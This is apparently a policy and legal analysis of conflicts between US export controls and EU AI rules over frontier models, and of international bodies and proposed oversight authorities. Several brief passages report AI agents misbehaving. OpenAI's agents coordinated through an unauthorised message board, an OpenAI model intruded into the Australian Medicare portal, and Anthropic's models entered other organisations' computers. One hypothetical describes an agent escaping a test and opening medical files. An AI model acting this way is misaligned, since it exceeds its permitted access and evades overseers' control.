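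Allies had less success against the June export order, which cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of a British exemption. The prime minister's spokesman denied that Britain had asked for one (vc.ru, *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*). Australian security agencies also lost access. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, later said the United States should not have withheld Mythos from its closest intelligence partners (Head Topics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*).

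The European Commission spent months trying to get access to Mythos. In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that the company also told the Commission it needed the US government's permission, although Washington had not yet issued the export order. When the order came, the Commission warned that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1.

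### When both governments issue orders

Suppose Juniper, the imaginary Californian model, is on sale in Europe, and the EU's AI Office orders its maker to give European evaluators access within two weeks. A few days later, the US Commerce Department sends the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person uses Juniper. The company cuts off its European customers, as Anthropic did in June. The evaluators are also foreign persons, so the company needs a licence before it can give them the access the AI Office ordered.

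The EU's AI Act entitles the AI Office to test the model and has no exception for a company whose home government forbids it to cooperate. A company that refuses could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A wilful breach of US export law can bring a fine of $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The company should first apply for a licence to admit the evaluators, because a letter of this kind requires permission for access rather than forbidding it. Applying would also help the company's case before the Commission, which can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. A company that had sought a licence and handed over its own test results could argue that it had done everything the law allowed. The Commission might answer that refusing access is intentional whatever the reason, and take the American order into account only by reducing the fine.

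The AI Office could also appoint an American expert to test Juniper in San Francisco and send the scores to Brussels. US officials might object that the expert was acting for a foreign government, so the company would want those officials' written agreement first.

If Washington refused both routes, the company would almost certainly obey it. The company could challenge the letter in court, since the legal basis of the June order was doubtful, but it would risk prosecution if it defied the letter before a judge ruled. OpenAI faced no such order over GPT-5.6, yet it waited for the administration's agreement in July before launching the model widely, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

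The Commission's strongest sanction, ordering the company to withdraw Juniper from the European market, would be of little use here because the American letter would already have had that effect. The Commission could still impose a fine, which would matter to a company with other models to sell in Europe. The most likely outcome is a negotiation that ends with the evaluators getting access late, as ENISA did.

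The company's position would be much weaker if Washington had only made a request, like the one in September. A developer that turned away the AI Office on that basis would be breaking European law and could not plead that American law required it to.

The Commission's position would be weaker if the company had never sold Juniper in Europe. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, finds it unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that its maker blocks in the EU but someone uses to hack European systems.

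### Comity and foreign compulsion

Courts have long dealt with conflicting national laws, mostly in cases about cartels and evidence. They often apply *comity*, the practice of respecting another state's laws and interests without being strictly required to.

A court usually asks first whether the company could have obeyed both laws. In *Hartford Fire*, a case about London reinsurers, the US Supreme Court found no conflict because British law allowed the reinsurers' conduct but did not require it. The European Court of Justice reasoned the same way in *Wood Pulp*, where American law permitted export cartels without requiring anyone to join one. An American policy of encouraging secrecy about models would therefore not excuse a developer in Europe, though an order that forbade disclosure might.

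If the conflict is real, an American court may weigh the two countries' interests. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in an Iowa plane crash wanted documents from the French manufacturers, and a French statute made it a crime to supply evidence for foreign lawsuits outside treaty channels. The Supreme Court held that the statute did not prevent an American judge from ordering the documents. It pointed lower courts to five considerations:

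- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far each country's important interests would suffer

These considerations would favour a narrow request for Juniper's hacking scores over a demand for everything the company knows about the model. But they would not decide the dispute in Europe, because the Court of Justice does not apply the American test. American judges also tend to give more weight to American interests, and European judges may favour European ones.

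Under the *foreign-compulsion defence*, a company is not liable for conduct that another government forced on it. Chinese makers of vitamin C made a version of this argument after American buyers sued them for fixing prices. A jury awarded the buyers about $147 million in 2013. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that judges must consider a foreign government's account of its own law respectfully but need not accept it. A federal appeals court threw out the case in 2021 on grounds of comity, finding that Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices.

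European courts accept a similar defence in competition law when a member state's legislation leaves a company no choice. They would have to extend that defence to cover a developer that broke the AI Act because of an American export order. A court would also want to know how the order came about. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a case involving Swiss bank secrecy, the US Supreme Court treated a company's good-faith efforts to produce documents as central. Judges would have little sympathy for a developer that had lobbied the US government for a ban and then used it as a defence in the EU.

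### Laws that forbid cooperation

A *blocking statute* forbids people to obey certain foreign laws or demands. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It revised the list of laws the statute covers in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. European companies may not comply with the listed laws without the Commission's permission, and can sue to recover losses those laws cause.

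The 2018 list does not include American export controls on AI. The Commission can add laws to it, but the statute mainly binds EU companies and residents. The statute could forbid Juniper's Irish subsidiary from carrying out the Commerce Department's order, but not the parent company in San Francisco, which controls the model.

The statute has also done little to change companies' behaviour. The French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project in 2018 because it feared losing American finance. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), a dispute over a German telephone contract, the Court of Justice held that the ban applied even without a specific American order. But it also held that judges must consider whether enforcing the ban would cause the company disproportionate losses. A developer that depended on American chips and customers could make a strong case that it would.

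China's version is broader. Article 36 of its 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office, which sent information requests to some Chinese developers in August, probably counts as such a body. A company such as Moonshot could therefore need the Chinese government's permission to hand over training records, while European law requires it to answer on time.

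A dispute over auditing shows how a government can use access to a large market to overcome such a ban. American law requires inspectors to check the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, but for years China refused to let them see audit papers. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove about 200 Chinese companies from those exchanges if China kept refusing. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors examined the papers in Hong Kong that autumn.

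China yielded because its companies wanted American investors. The European Commission has less to offer a developer that releases its model weights for free, because the developer earns little from the Europeans who download them.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a drug suspect's emails, which Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant did not apply there. The government replied that Microsoft's staff in the United States could retrieve the emails, so nobody would have to search anything in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016.

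Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. The law requires communications and cloud companies to give American investigators data they control, wherever they store it, if the investigators have valid legal process. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group have warned that American authorities can therefore demand data that Amazon and Microsoft hold in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

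To reduce conflicts, the CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements that allow each country's investigators to send orders for evidence of serious crimes directly to the other's companies. Its agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and its agreement with Australia in 2024. If an American order concerns a customer who is neither American nor living in the United States, and obeying it would break the law of a country with such an agreement, the company may ask a judge to cancel the order. The judge then weighs both countries' interests.

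This system could help investigators obtain the chat records of someone who used a frontier model to plan a crime. It covers only customers' communications and records in criminal cases, so it does not help a regulator test the model. Governments could copy its design for model testing by agreeing in advance which agencies may ask developers for access and when a developer may object.

### Source code in trade agreements

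Trade agreements limit some demands in advance. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a government may not make the sale of software from another member country conditional on access to its source code or to an algorithm expressed in that code. The rule is meant to stop governments from passing trade secrets to local competitors.

The agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may require a company to provide code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore demand Juniper's source code after an accident, but could not make every American developer deposit its code before selling a model to Canadians.

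The EU has accepted similar clauses in its agreements with Japan and Britain, again with exceptions for regulators, but it has no such agreement with the United States. The US government has also become less supportive of these clauses. In 2023 it withdrew its support for a source-code rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home.

These clauses would seldom stop a safety test, because evaluators can learn a great deal by sending a model questions, without seeing any code. Model weights probably fall outside the usual wording, since they are produced by a training run rather than written by a programmer. A developer could argue that weights are part of an algorithm, but the agreement protects only algorithms expressed in source code. Even if a government broke the rule, the developer would normally have to persuade its own government to bring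 a complaint.

### Retaliation

The United States can also press the EU to drop a demand by threatening the bloc's trade. In July 2026, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms. Soares reports that Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

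Similar threats in 2025 went beyond tariffs. That August, Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online content, from entering the United States.

The chip threat matters most for frontier AI because European data centres depend on American-designed chips. If the Commission fined an American developer for refusing an inspection, Washington could slow the supply of chips that Europe needs to build its own models. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on market access. A large majority of member states would have to support using it, and some depend heavily on American trade and defence.

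The threats have not stopped the Commission from fining technology companies, and no public evidence shows that they delayed its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. They could still affect which cases it pursues. A fine for refusing to hand over documents is easier to defend abroad than an order to withdraw a popular American model that European officials consider too dangerous.

### Ways to avoid a collision

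Governments can avoid many of these conflicts by relying on each other's work. The table shows the position for frontier models as of early December 2026.

| Method | What it requires | In use? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition: one regulator accepts another's inspection | Comparable standards, trust in the other inspectors, and legal authority to accept their findings | No known agreement |
| Joint testing: two agencies test a model together | The developer's consent, secure access for both agencies, and any export licence needed | Yes, occasionally and by agreement |
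| Shared reports: one agency gives another its findings | Permission to share, and rules to protect secrets | Published reports, yes; no known regular exchange of confidential ones between Washington and Brussels |

Mutual recognition would save developers the most work, but it takes longest to arrange. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement never fully came into operation. They tried again in 2017, and American officials finished assessing the inspectors of every EU country in 2019. Both sides already had detailed, binding standards for making medicines. But the United States has no binding federal standard for frontier models, and the White House has not published its voluntary one, so the Commission has little to compare with its own rules.

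Joint testing is easier because the agencies do not need identical laws. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint testing of every model would have avoided the September dispute only if the White House had given up its head start. A fixed timetable might be more acceptable. The June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners, and American agencies could take the first half and British agencies the second.

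Other countries are starting with more limited cooperation. On 12 November Britain and Norway said they would strengthen cooperation by sharing good practice on testing and knowledge of advanced models' risks (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*), but the statement gives neither country access to a model.

Sharing reports can help when the home government will not give foreign regulators access to the model. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if an agreement protects it adequately. American testers could examine Juniper and send their results to the Commission, which could then decide whether it still needed its own test. To rely on those results, the Commission would have to trust that the Americans had tested for the right things and reported everything important.

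Britain's institute already publishes some of its findings, which any government can read. According to The Star, it released its results on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model. But a public report has to omit details that would help an attacker, and other countries often need those details to repair their own systems.

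## Does any international body already have power over frontier AI?

As of early December 2026, no international body can inspect, license or restrict a frontier model on its own authority. The UN Security Council could order every state to control such models, but it has never done so. Other international arrangements are either non-binding or bind only the states that join them.

| Body or agreement | Binds states? | Binds companies? | Can inspect? |
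|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Yes, all of them, unless a permanent member vetoes | Only through national law | Could order a state to admit inspectors |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Those that ratify it, once it is in force | Only through national law | No |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | No | No | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China's proposal) | Members only, on the agreement's terms | No known power | No known power |
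| OECD and G7 reporting | No | No | No |
| Network of AI institutes | No | No | Only with the developer's consent |
| Standards bodies such as ISO | No | If a law or contract refers to the standard | Private auditors check companies that ask |
| Paris Call | No | No | No |

### The Security Council and its veto

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order states to respond to anything it decides is a threat to international peace. All 193 UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The threat does not have to be military. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though it issued no Chapter VII orders in response.

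The closest precedent for AI is UN Security Council Resolution 1540. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That April, the Council unanimously adopted the resolution, which bound every state without requiring its signature. It ordered states to ban terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to secure dangerous materials, and to control their export.

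A similar resolution could order every state to require its developers to secure the weights of models that help people build pathogens. It would affect companies only through the laws their governments then passed. It would also establish a shared recognition of danger, which a single government such as Brazil's cannot do alone.

Resolution 1540 gave states six months to report on their laws, but a year and a half after that deadline, 62 of the 191 UN members had not reported. More than 180 have since done so, but the Security Council's committee visits only states that invite it, and a report can describe an export control that nobody enforces. The Council has gone much further against individual countries, as in 1991, when it made Iraq accept weapons inspectors after the Gulf War.

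UN Security Council Resolution 1540 might already cover a few models. It requires states to control technology that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, if that technology is on a national control list or covered by relevant treaties or arrangements. A government that put the weights of a model skilled in biology on its control list could argue that the resolution applies to them. That reading is a stretch, because the diplomats who drafted the text were thinking of physical items such as centrifuges and pathogens.

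The main obstacle to a new resolution is the veto. A binding decision needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no vote against it from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Nearly every frontier developer is based in one of those five countries, so the governments with the most to lose from a binding decision can each block it.

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Earlier meetings, starting with one Britain held in July 2023, dealt with AI more broadly, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). A European diplomat quoted in The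 Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said such risks fall "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". But the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes UN members as divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American position when he told the UN Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). A year earlier, he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

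China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. These statements do not commit China to allowing foreign inspections of its AI laboratories.

Resolution 1540 passed partly because it targeted private groups that all five permanent members feared and did not restrict the members' own arsenals. An AI resolution would have the best chance of passing if it did something similar. At the September meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A ban on terrorists' use of models might avoid a veto, but a limit on training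 runs in California or Beijing would not, at least under the present American government.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The EU and 11 other non-members, including the United States, helped negotiate it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

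States that join the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have ways to assess and reduce risks, give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. These duties fully cover public authorities and companies working for them. For other companies, including most frontier developers in their ordinary business, each government may either apply these duties or take "other appropriate measures".

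The convention's exemptions exclude much of what worries governments about frontier models. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an agent that escapes from a test and opens people's medical files, but probably not a model that merely becomes dangerous inside a laboratory.

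Monitoring is light. Each member state must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a government, examine a model or hear individuals' complaints.

A state that signs the convention must also ratify it before these duties take effect, and the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. In March 2026 the European Parliament approved the EU's accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the EU's member governments still had to give final approval, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. North Macedonia signed in May but still had to check its own laws before it could ratify, as the Macedonian outlet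 Meta.mk reported, so neither step counted towards the five.

The United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed too, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast. The United States signed under the Biden administration and looks very unlikely to ratify while the White House opposes global governance of AI.

### A dialogue, a panel and a deadline

The UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can recommend rules on AI but cannot impose them. In 2025 it created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, companies and civil society, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. It limited both to non-military uses of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres described the panel as an "early warning system" that would inform the dialogue (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build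 Safe Systems*).

At the dialogue's meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres called for a global system of AI governance and a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control, according to Africanews. The meeting had no power to adopt either proposal.

The panel published its first short report, on AI agents, on 21 September. The report examined the Hugging Face break-in and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, reports that two days later the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The panel cannot demand a company's logs or query an unreleased model. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*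 (2026) reports that Guterres could only encourage experts at the laboratories to engage with it.

Finland and Norway launched the joint appeal for mandatory testing on the day the panel's report came out. The President of the Republic of Finland's page for *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement does not itself create one. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

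At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In other remarks that day, he asked them only to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX. The softer request is closer to what he can expect, because a secretary-general has a platform and a staff but no authority over member states. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

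The summit's organisers wanted principles and methods that countries could adapt, not a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. WAM (2026) reports that Guterres told the meeting he did not assume one model would suit everyone, and that he proposed comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents.

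The case for that modest agenda is strongest in poor countries. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. A government with no inspectors would gain little from a right to inspect frontier models. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would give these countries some computing power for their own tests.

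### China's new organisation

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

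The 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization became founding members, according to Xinhua, but agreements of this kind usually take effect only after enough governments ratify them. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) reports that the organization aims to promote cooperation and make AI safe, fair and beneficial. The reported aims include no power to test models or give orders to companies.

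The organisation could still be useful for agreeing on standards and sharing technology, especially for countries that use Chinese open-weight models. It need not become a rival bloc to the Western initiatives. Guterres attended the signing, and Kazakhstan later also joined the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

### Reports and joint tests

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through its Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental research and standards body, runs the code's reporting system. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they find risks, test models, secure them and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

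About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, sent the OECD the first reports in April 2025. The answers make it easier to compare companies, and a journalist or regulator can later quote them back to the company. But companies write their own answers, the OECD does not audit them, and a company that does not take part faces no penalty.

The network of government AI institutes has technical skill but no legal power. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint exercises to find out why two teams testing the same model can get different results. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download, so the testers did not need Meta's help. To test a closed model, they need the developer's consent and perhaps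 the US government's, as Britain's institute discovered in September.

### Who signed the Paris Call?

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers that ended with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers promise to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

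That last promise goes beyond most of the EU's AI Act, which may not apply to models that companies don't release. Other parts are weaker. Under Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements for reporting serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

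Reports differ on how many governments signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the Canadian government's signing-day list, which also includes four civil-society groups.

| Date of the count | Origin of the count | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Canadian government | 6 | 10 |
| 10 November | Dutch government | 9 | 9 |
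| 23 November | Macron, speaking to the Bridgetown summit | 18 | 11 "AI leaders" |

The six governments on the Canadian list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The three added countries took part in the meeting, but the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan did not count them among the first signatories. Either they signed within a day or the Dutch list wrongly includes countries that only attended. Macron's higher figure is plausible because the call remains open to new signatories.

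Who is missing from the lists matters more than the exact total. Neither November list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did attend, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A voluntary text can gain legal force if a law refers to it. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard will be presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Developers may comply another way, but they must then prove that their method works, so most will probably choose the standard.

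Courts can treat such standards as law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had swollen and cracked the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The European Court of Justice held that the European standard for the stone was part of EU law, even though a private standards body had written it and nobody had to use it.

California's SB 53 works less directly, by requiring large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate international standards. If Juniper's maker promised to test the model using a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, California could enforce that promise.

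Trade law also pushes governments to follow international standards. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must base their technical rules for goods on these standards where suitable ones exist. The EU once allowed only a European species of fish to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru challenged the rule at the WTO, citing a voluntary international food standard that allowed a Pacific species to be sold as a kind of sardine. Peru won in 2002, and the EU changed its rule. An ISO test for AI models might become a benchmark in the same way, but the WTO requirement covers goods, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet is providing a service.

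Contracts can have the same effect without any government. ISO published a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, and private auditors certify companies that meet it. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer without a certificate, or an insurer could charge that developer more. The certificate shows that a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and kept records, but not that any particular model is safe. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and its models entered other organisations' computers the following year.

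Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before selling in a market. Governments could impose this condition through their own laws, on the same territorial basis as the AI Act, but they would first have to replace phrases in the principles such as "where appropriate" with duties a court could apply.

### Have companies kept their promises?

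The best record of compliance comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, and later 20, promised to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. The deadline was the next summit, in February 2025. By spring 2025, about 12 of the 20 had published a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

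That is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published frameworks before the summit. The practice was harder to keep up. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

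Supporters of voluntary agreements can point out that some of the terms later became binding. The OECD's definition of an AI system, part of a non-binding recommendation that governments endorsed, appears almost unchanged in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. In Seoul, companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and 19 months later California required it by law. State legislators had their own reasons, so Seoul does not deserve all the credit, but it is easier to pass a law when the largest companies have already promised to do what it requires.

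The sceptics' best evidence is how the companies that signed have behaved. OpenAI had made the Seoul commitments and reported to the OECD before its model entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. OpenAI still took 29 days to tell the agency after its security team documented the intrusion. Neither the commitments nor the OECD reporting set a deadline for warning a foreign victim. Voluntary promises may also do some harm if governments accept them in place of laws.

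Both sides are partly right, because the agreements have affected what companies write down and what legislators later require much more than what companies do when disclosure is embarrassing. The Paris Call does not yet change that, since a signatory that waited another 29 days to report an intrusion could still claim to have kept its commitments.

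## What international authority has been proposed, and how would it work?

Most proposals for a stronger international authority follow one of four designs, which differ mainly in who decides whether a company may train a dangerous model. The decision could be made by a national regulator that an international body has checked, by the international body itself, by governments in the text of a treaty, or by a laboratory that several governments own together. As of early December 2026, no government has adopted any of these designs.

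| Design | Members | Trigger | Power | Penalty | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying countries | Any state that meets the standards | A country's regulation falls short | Audit governments and publish the results | Members refuse to trade in AI and chips | Members cannot afford to shut out a great power |
| Licensing agency | States that accept its decisions | A company plans a large training run | Approve, test or pause the run | Loss of the licence, which states enforce | Governments must let outsiders overrule them |
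| Training cap | The United States and China first, then everyone | Training above a fixed amount of computation | Forbid training and some research | Loss of chips, then sanctions, then disruption | Two rivals must agree and keep agreeing |
| Joint laboratory | States that fund it | Dangerous work anywhere else | Exclusive right to do that work | Members close other projects at home | One institution holds the most powerful models |

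### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes *jurisdictional certification*, in which an international body certifies countries' regulation rather than individual companies. The proposed International AI Organization would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then audit each country to see whether its laws contain the standards and whether its officials can enforce them. The scheme excludes military AI.

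The proposal's example of a standard would have each country require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, and another to do any large-scale training. The owner of a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. National regulators would issue all three, so Juniper's maker would deal only with American officials and would not have to show its secrets to foreigners. A country with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

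Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In the stronger version, a country must write these bans into its own law to be certified. International agreements are often hard to enforce because each member would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to others. Writing the bans into domestic law would make the punishment automatic, and a government that wanted to avoid imposing it would have to change that law. Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, others could leave in turn.

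The import ban would be hard to enforce on ordinary goods. A customs officer inspecting a washing machine cannot tell whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design it. A ban on buying access to the model would be much easier to enforce.

Trade law would probably allow countries to ban imports if they applied the bans fairly. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against how the United States ran the scheme, because in practice it required other countries to copy its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some exporters. The United States then began accepting programmes that worked as well as its own, and in 2001 the judges rejected a further challenge from Malaysia. An AI ban would also have to accept different national laws that achieve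 similar safety.

### How well aviation audits and financial blacklists work

The proposal borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how governments oversee their airlines. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but national regulators act on its standards. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it concludes that the country falls short of those standards.

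In 2015 ICAO auditors found serious gaps in Thailand's aviation oversight. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating that December. Under this pressure, Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO cleared Thailand in October 2017, more than two years after the audit, but the FAA did not restore its rating until 2025.

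Even the most trusted regulator can fail, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. An audit of American AI regulation could miss a similar weakness, though foreign regulators would still be free to act on their own.

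Trager and colleagues also draw on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It places countries that fall short on a "grey" list, or on a "black" list in the worst cases. Banks do much of the enforcement because they fear huge fines and losing access to dollars.

There is good evidence that these lists change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The evidence that the lists reduce crime is much weaker. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still applied them poorly. An AI organisation could have the same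 problem if countries adopted its template laws but did not hire staff to test AI models.

The FATF is also gentler with powerful countries. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF suspended its membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it.

### Trager's standards body

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay dated 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes an international authority that governments could set up within months and that would not need a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

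Trager proposes an international body whose standards governments would adopt in their own law. It would certify the countries that met the standards and name those that did not, but it would have no right to send inspectors into companies. The standards could require outside evaluation and forbid models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also allow AI to develop the next generation of AI only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body could check compliance using data from companies that supply computing power and information that leading developers agree to share.

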